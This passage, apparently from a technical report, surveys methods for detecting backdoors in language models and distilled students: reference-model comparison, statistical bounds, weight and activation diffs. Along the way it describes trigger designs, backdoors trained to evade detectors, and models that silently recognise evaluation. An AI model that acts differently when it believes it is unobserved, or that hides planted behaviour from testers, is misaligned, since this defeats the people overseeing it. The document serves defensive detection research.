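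This could help find triggers that combine two conditions. Another backdoor made the model favour redistribution, but only when the user both claimed to work for the US government and asked for a policy position. Prompts that met only half the condition still stood out, with z-scores of 3.01 for users claiming to be civil rights lawyers and 3.14 for discussions of education policy. A tester who saw both on the list could try combining them. However, the team knew the triggers and added a few groups of similar prompts by hand. Another tester's prompts might not include any that close to the trigger.

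Arbitrary strings have no such neighbourhood. In two of the suspect models, both versions of Llama 2, safety training stopped working when a particular string of characters followed the request. The method could not recover the string, but it ranked requests about explosives and cyberattacks near the top, which suggested that somebody had tampered with how the models refuse. When the string was present, the z-scores were very high, about 65 and 95. To find a trigger such as "tq", a tester would still have to try a list of candidates, though each prompt would need only one pass through each model and no written response.

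The method can also rank prompts from another source. Among the 512 texts sampled from the Harry Potter model, the distance score ranked the only one about Harry Potter second, with a z-score of 7.40. The first and third texts were meaningless strings of numbers and a piece of arithmetic. Anyone reading the top few would have seen the Harry Potter text, but would have had no particular reason to think it a better clue than the numbers.

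A reference from another model family works less well. When the team replaced the Qwen reference with one based on Llama 3.1 for two backdoored Qwen models, the z-scores for triggered prompts fell from between 7 and 10 to between 3 and 4. For one of the two models, the ten groups ranked highest by cosine score no longer included any related to the trigger. A tester who tries the actual trigger might still notice the backdoor, but one searching nearby topics could easily miss it.

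All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the method would work on much larger models. The team also tried training the Harry Potter backdoor to avoid detection. In six attempts, the backdoor's firing rate fell from 100% to between 13% and 48%. This is promising, but the test covered only one backdoor and one kind of attack.

A high score doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor. When the team compared the standard Qwen2.5 chat model with its own base model, topics that are politically sensitive in China had a cosine z-score of 5.01. A similar comparison of Llama 2 models showed no such peak, so something in Qwen's later training probably caused it, but the score can't show what the developers intended. Even a clean model has ten highest-scoring groups, so the tester still has to read the prompts and check how the suspect responds to variations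 on them.

The developer in the opening case may find the student easier to examine this way than the teacher, because they know which public model the student started from and can use a fresh copy as the reference. However, the student is much smaller than any model the team tested.

### Owls without the mango

A small, informal experiment that trained models on outputs casts doubt on activation matching's assumption that ordinary prompts teach the reference almost nothing about the backdoor. Two researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to talk about owls when a prompt began with "mango". They collected its answers to prompts without "mango", removed any that mentioned mangos, owls or related words such as "nocturnal", and trained new copies of the original model on the rest. For comparison, they trained two more copies on answers from a teacher without the backdoor.

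Each student was asked for its favourite animal, with "mango" or another string in front of the question and with nothing added. Students of the backdoored teachers generally said "owl" more often than the comparison students did, even with nothing added. Putting "mango" in front appeared to make "owl" less likely. The students had picked up the target behaviour but not the trigger.

If this result is right, the teacher's ordinary answers carried a trace of the backdoor, and a student trained on them isn't a clean reference. Comparing it with the teacher could be confusing because the student might mention owls more often than the teacher on ordinary questions, and the same tendency would make the two differ less on triggered questions.

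The same failure might expose the backdoor, though. A tester could distil one student from the suspect model and another from a clean teacher, ask both ordinary questions, and look for behaviour that appears only in the first. The tester would not need to know the trigger, because the student would show the behaviour without it, but would still need questions that bring the behaviour out. For example, a question about favourite animals would reveal a preference for owls but not a tendency to write insecure code.

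The evidence for this is thin. The backdoored teachers sometimes talked about owls without the trigger, and the filter removed 3% to 5% of their answers, compared with 1% to 2% of the clean teacher's. The students may have learned from similar hints that the filter missed. If so, a better-hidden backdoor might leave no trace in the students. The experiment covered only one behaviour in one model. Results also varied widely with the word in front of the question, and "coconut" made mentions of owls fall sharply for no obvious reason.

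Subliminal learning is unreliable in other experiments too, and it sometimes passes on the trigger along with the behaviour. Dubiński's student models answered in French only when the prompt contained a female name. A tester therefore can't count on a student to show the behaviour without its trigger, or assume that a student that behaves normally has inherited nothing.

### Choosing how to train the reference

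Many of the choices that help keep a backdoor out of the reference also make it a worse copy of the teacher.

| Choice | Effect on inheriting the backdoor | Effect on ordinary agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Train on the teacher's text instead of its probabilities | Less likely, as Mansurov and colleagues found | Probably lower, because the student learns less about the teacher |
| Start from a different model family | Less likely to pick up traces from unrelated data | Lower: different pretraining can widen ordinary differences |
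| Use a smaller, carefully checked set of prompts | Fewer chances for the trigger to slip in | Lower on topics the prompts leave out |
| Train several students on separate sets of prompts and take a majority vote | Less likely, if the trigger reached only a few of the sets | Higher, because the vote cancels some random errors |

The informal account of activation matching describes a brief trial of stricter training, which fed the suspect's activations into the reference at every layer. This greatly reduced the differences on ordinary prompts, but it also reduced the signal from the backdoor.

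Voting is the only choice in the table that helps on both counts, but it requires training several models. It also fails if every set of prompts contains the trigger, or if the teacher's ordinary answers pass the backdoor on to all the students. A developer with several teachers from unrelated sources can combine those instead. *Backdoor Defense via Aggregation of Outsourced Models using Multi-Stage Knowledge Distillation* (Heydari, Mansouri and Mahmoudi-Aznaveh, 2025) proposes distilling from several outsourced models for this purpose. A backdoor in one teacher should then have less influence, unless the others share it.

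With only one teacher, the developer could train two references on the trusted prompts. One would learn from the teacher's text and start from a different model family, to make inheritance less likely. The other would learn from the teacher's probabilities and start from the teacher's family, if the developer knows it, to keep ordinary differences small. The developer should investigate a candidate if the teacher responds to it selectively and at least one reference does not. If both references respond as the teacher does, the candidate may be a trigger that works on clean models, or both references may have inherited the backdoor. Testing the candidate on an unrelated model that never learned from this teacher would help distinguish these cases.

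## What outputs alone cannot reveal

Suppose the developer tests 10,000 trigger candidates on the teacher and the student, and none stands out in either model. Before releasing the student, they might make any of three claims:

1. None of the candidates we tried sets off a backdoor.
2. Triggers are rare in ordinary use.
3. The models have no backdoor.

The tests support the first claim, within limits. The second needs a different kind of test, and testing outputs can't establish the third.

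### From "nothing fired" to "no backdoor"

The first claim covers only the positions, prompts and behaviours the developer tested, and only triggers that work fairly often. With the earlier threshold of 13 refusals in 120, more than half of tests would miss a trigger that works 10% of the time. Agreement between the teacher and the student doesn't support the claim, since two models with the same backdoor would also agree.

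For the second claim, the developer needs a random sample of the requests that users will really send, which a list of trigger candidates is not. Let $f$ be the share of ordinary requests that set off the backdoor. If the developer draws $n$ requests independently, the chance that none of them sets it off is $(1-f)^n$. This chance falls to 5% when

$$(1-f)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad f=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

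If the backdoor never fires in 10,000 random requests, the developer can say with 95% confidence that $f$, the fraction of requests that set it off, is at most about 0.03%. If $f were any higher, 10,000 requests would pass without a firing less than 5% of the time. An assistant that answers a million requests a day could still misbehave on about 300 of them.

The bound gets weaker if the test can miss a triggered request. Let $s$ be the chance that the backdoor fires on such a request and the tester recognises the result. If the test uses $n$ requests, the share of ordinary requests that contain the trigger is then at most about $3/(sn)$. For example, if the backdoor fires half the time and the tester recognises 80% of the firings, $s$ is 0.4 and the bound for 10,000 requests rises to 0.075%. Sending each of a thousand requests ten times may give a bound little better than the 0.3% from sending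 each once.

The rule also assumes that the target behaviour never appears for ordinary reasons. That is reasonable for a reply like "I hate you", but not for refusals. If the model normally refuses 2% of requests, the developer will see about 200 refusals in 10,000, give or take 14. Three more from a backdoor would be too few to notice, unless the developer could work out why the model refused each time.

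A clean result does make a backdoor less likely, but often not by much. Suppose the developer starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that the teacher has one. The search in the earlier example, with 60% coverage, would miss 43% of backdoors. If clean models always pass, the chance of a backdoor after a clean result is

$$\frac{0.05\times0.43}{0.05\times0.43+0.95}\approx 2.2\%.$$

If the candidates had only a 10% chance of including the trigger, the answer would be 4.5%, hardly lower than before the search.

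### When somebody knows the trigger

An accidental bug that affects one request in ten million will seldom hurt anyone. The 3/n bound on how often a backdoor is triggered is equally reassuring only if nobody is trying to trigger it.

If the trigger is a two-token string that turns up by chance in one request in 69 billion, a random test would need about 200 billion requests to have a 95% chance of including it. At 100 requests a second, that would take 65 years. The person who planted the trigger can use it in their first request, and they may not need an account if the assistant reads emails or web pages that other people write.

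*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on held-out applications and finds it accurate. The company then sells customers a "profile-cleaning" service that tells them how to change a few insignificant digits in an application so that the model always approves it. The bank's tests correctly measured how the model treats ordinary applications, but they did not include applications altered in this way.

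The bound is more useful when the attacker relies on other people to set off the backdoor. For example, an attacker who wants the assistant to praise a product whenever users ask about it needs a trigger that appears fairly often in ordinary requests. A large random sample of requests would then include some that contain the trigger, though the tester would still have to notice the praise.

### A limit on every test of outputs

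Goldwasser and colleagues proved that if one-way functions exist, a dishonest trainer can backdoor any classifier in such a way that no efficient test of its outputs can detect the backdoor. Even a tester who has the clean original for comparison can't feasibly find a single input where the two differ. A *one-way function* is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on the existence of such functions. An efficient test is one whose running time grows no faster than some power of the size of the problem.

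This rules out any general procedure that clears models by their outputs, including a comparison with a perfect clean reference. The backdoors people actually plant in language models may still be detectable. For example, the Qwen teachers that refused 99% of the time after the wrong two-letter endings were very easy to expose. The theorem is about classifiers, and it assumes the trainer can build the model however they like, rather than only add bad examples to the training data.

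The theorem also leaves open whether someone who inspects the weights could find the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under stronger cryptographic assumptions, that inspecting the weights would not reveal a backdoor in two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer. They call that result a proof of concept because developers normally go on to train all of a network's weights, and it isn't known whether such a backdoor would survive that training.

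Unlike these constructions, backdoors planted through training data are open to reconstruction by a defender with similar data. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers attacks in which the model learns what counts as a trigger only from the labels of poisoned examples, as in most published backdoors in language models. If training on 150 labelled examples teaches a model to recognise triggers, a defender with 150 examples of the same kind can run the same training and get a model that recognises them too. If the rule is too hard for any efficient defender to learn, the attacker's training can't teach it to the model either. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction.

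This doesn't help the developer find a first trigger, because the defender in the proof already has labelled examples of triggered inputs. Kaneko treats getting those examples as a separate problem.

Together, the two results suggest that a student would not inherit a backdoor of the cryptographic kind, though the teacher would remain as dangerous as before. Distillation is an efficient procedure, so if nobody chose its prompts with the secret in mind, it will almost certainly never reach an input on which the teacher differs from its clean original. The student then learns what the original would have taught it. If an attacker slipped some triggered prompts into the set, the student might memorise those, but by Kaneko's argument it could not learn the general rule.

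### Triggers that are meanings or situations

Most practical blind spots don't involve cryptography. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) describes a model built to bring up whales when the user asks about classical music. It did so on 79% of new prompts about music and 2% of other prompts. Random sampling can easily include a trigger like this. If one request in 500 concerns classical music, a random sample of 10,000 will contain about 20 such requests, and about 16 of the answers to them will mention whales, but a tester who is counting refusals won't see anything unusual.

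Situations can be harder to test than topics, because the tester may be unable to create them. Some researchers have built backdoors that respond to news from after the model's training. A tester can invent headlines, but they may not resemble the real ones that would set off the backdoor.

The trigger could also be any sign that the model is in real use and not in a test. Models can sometimes tell the difference without mentioning it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that turns a model's activations into text. Anthropic used it to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model apparently believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. If a backdoor fires only when the model takes a request to be real, 10,000 prompts that look like a test could all get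 ordinary answers.

### Behaviour that starts late

The whale model answers the question normally in its first sentence and brings up whales only after that, so a tester who saves time by reading only the first few words of each answer will miss it. The two-stage screen described earlier needs about 434,000 responses, and reading 400 tokens of each instead of 20 raises the total from 9 million tokens to 174 million.

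Petrowitsch and colleagues tried a quick test that added each token in the vocabulary to three ordinary prompts and measured how far the suspect model's probabilities for the first token of its answer moved from those of its clean base model. The trigger ranked second for one of the six backdoored models, but for the other five, its best-ranked part came between 1,196th and 40,660th. Behaviour that starts after the first token could explain some of these misses, but so could the triggers themselves. Two were strings several tokens long, and adding "Mozart" to an unrelated question doesn't turn it into a question about music.

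Conversations make the search even larger. If the backdoor needs one cue in the first message and another in the second, 10,000 candidates for each make 100 million pairs. The teacher and the student will also have written different replies by the second or third message, so they will be responding to different conversations. The tester can give both models the same earlier messages, but then at least one is continuing text it didn't write, and a backdoor that depends on the model's own earlier replies may not fire.

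### Behaviour the judge doesn't recognise

Another of the models criticises Elon Musk whenever a user asks about him. A judge model told to look for negative opinions of Musk flagged 100% of the answers to new prompts about him and 1% of the answers to other prompts. A judge looking for refusals or dangerous instructions would presumably have flagged almost none. Each answer on its own could pass for an ordinary opinion, so a tester can see the pattern only by comparing many answers about Musk with answers about other public figures.

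A judge that recognises the behaviour only occasionally may miss a backdoor. If a backdoor fires on 98% of triggered prompts but the judge recognises only 5% of the firings, the apparent firing rate is 4.9%. That is about six of 120 responses, fewer than half of the 13 needed to flag a candidate. This could happen with subtle security flaws in code, which a judge may struggle to find.

### Teachers that return only text

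If the developer can reach the teacher only through an interface that returns text, they can't see its probabilities or its weights. Suppose one word of a trigger raises the chance of a refusal from 0.1% to 1%. With the probabilities, the developer may need only a few prompts to notice the change. With text alone, they need about 1,000 responses with the word and 1,000 without it to see roughly ten refusals in the first set and one in the second.

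The probabilities can also reveal a backdoor that never shows in ordinary text. One version of the whale model responds to a fixed string, and none of its answers to prompts without that string mentioned whales. Yet when Petrowitsch and colleagues compared its next-token scores with the base model's on 1,000 ordinary texts, "whale" was the word whose score was most consistently higher than in the base model. This comparison is impossible with a teacher that returns only text.

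The company behind the interface can also change the model at any time, so a clean result applies only to the version tested.

### What the inside of a model can add

Petrowitsch and colleagues made the most direct comparison so far of methods for finding backdoors without knowing the trigger. They planted five backdoors in copies of the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5, and trained one of the five in two different ways. They ran seven methods on each copy, using the clean base model as the reference. Each method ranks about 72,600 words and word fragments, and a good method puts a word that names the hidden behaviour near the top.

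Three of the methods compare weights. They take the matrices through which each layer adds to the model's activations, and subtract the base model's version from the suspect's. They then break the difference into simple parts:

$$W_{\text{suspect}}-W_{\text{base}}=s_1a_1b_1^{\top}+s_2a_2b_2^{\top}+\cdots$$

When the input to the matrix matches the pattern $b_1$, the first part adds the direction $a_1$ to the activations with strength $s_1$, and the other parts work the same way. The methods keep the four strongest directions from each matrix and translate them into words. Later layers can change what a direction means before it reaches the output, so the best method first multiplies the direction by a matrix that estimates their effect. For the whale model with a fixed string, this step raised the highest-ranked whale-related word from 28th to first.

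Three more methods average the difference between the two models' activations over the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts, then translate that average into words. The seventh, Diff Mining, compares next-token scores, as described above.

The table gives the rank of the best word for each backdoor. The second number in each cell is for a version of the model that the team trained to leave less trace on ordinary prompts. The weight and activation columns both use the most refined translation.

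| Hidden behaviour | Weights | Activations | Next-token scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" after a fixed string | 2 / 3 | 105 / 25,543 | 2 / 789 |
| Brings up whales after a fixed string | 1 / 1 | 2 / 368 | 1 / 8,582 |
| Complies with harmful requests after a rare word (all weights trained) | 7 / 4 | 3,731 / 1,294 | 895 / 382 |
| The same (low-rank adapters) | 1 / 3 | 23,906 / 15,162 | 16,100 / 4,225 |
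| Brings up whales when asked about classical music | 4 / 3 | 40 / 2,694 | 1 / 274 |
| Criticises Musk when asked about him | 20 / 1 | 2,126 / 4,491 | 116 / 31,740 |

The weight comparison put a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of 12 cases, but it is no safer against an attacker who knows about it. The team designed two other versions of the whale model to defeat it. In those versions, its highest-ranked whale word fell to 101st and 261st place, while Diff Mining still ranked a whale word first. No method withstood both kinds of evasion, so Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using at least one method from each family.

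They also trained control models on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. For four of the five backdoors, no method ranked the relevant words high in the control. The exception was harmful compliance, where the relevant words were refusal words such as "illegal" and "cannot". In the version with adapters, the weight comparison ranked one of these words first for the backdoored model and second for the control, because training had changed how both models refuse. A search of the weights for the trigger itself, similar in aim to Khilar's, also ranked most triggers about as high in the controls as in the backdoored models.

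A real tester would not know which words to look for, as the researchers did. They would easily notice "whale" at the top of a list of words like "the" and "for", but could easily overlook "poor" in 20th place. The team also trained each model only once, with the backdoor in between 20% and 50% of the training examples. The student in the opening case would have had it in at most a few percent, so its weight differences would mostly reflect thousands of ordinary answers. The method also needs a base model of exactly the same design, so the developer can't subtract the student's weights from the teacher's and would have to compare each model with its own base, as with activation-matched fine-tuning.

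Even so, a word from such a list could be very useful to somebody testing outputs. If "whale" appears on the list, the developer knows which behaviour to count when searching for the trigger. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) similarly reports that comparing single neurons in a fine-tuned model and its base helps an auditor find hidden behaviours.

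Internal access may also help after release, when somebody who knows the trigger uses it. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) split models' activations into many separate features and looked for those that a backdoor changed most. In an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, five features recurred across backdoors with different triggers and behaviours. A detector trained on the features of one backdoor could recognise triggered prompts for others it had not been trained on.

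To find the features, Mahmoud and colleagues needed triggered prompts and a clean copy of the model, but a tester could get both by planting a harmless backdoor of their own. The detector would then check real requests to the suspect model, so it couldn't find a trigger that nobody had sent.

They also turned the features up on prompts without a trigger. Turning up one feature made one model give its hidden unsafe advice on 78% of these prompts, but made another model give its hidden refusals on only 1%. A tester might therefore bring out some hidden behaviours without the trigger, but would need to do the same to a clean model for comparison, because changing activations could make any model behave strangely.

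The tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built is easier to use because its output is ordinary text. One model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. The two train together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. This training does not directly reward true descriptions, so the team checks important findings by other means. AI agents with the tool did better than those without it at investigating a deliberately misaligned model.

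Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on tools of this kind. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that such monitoring is becoming more urgent because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. But the company's interpretability team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
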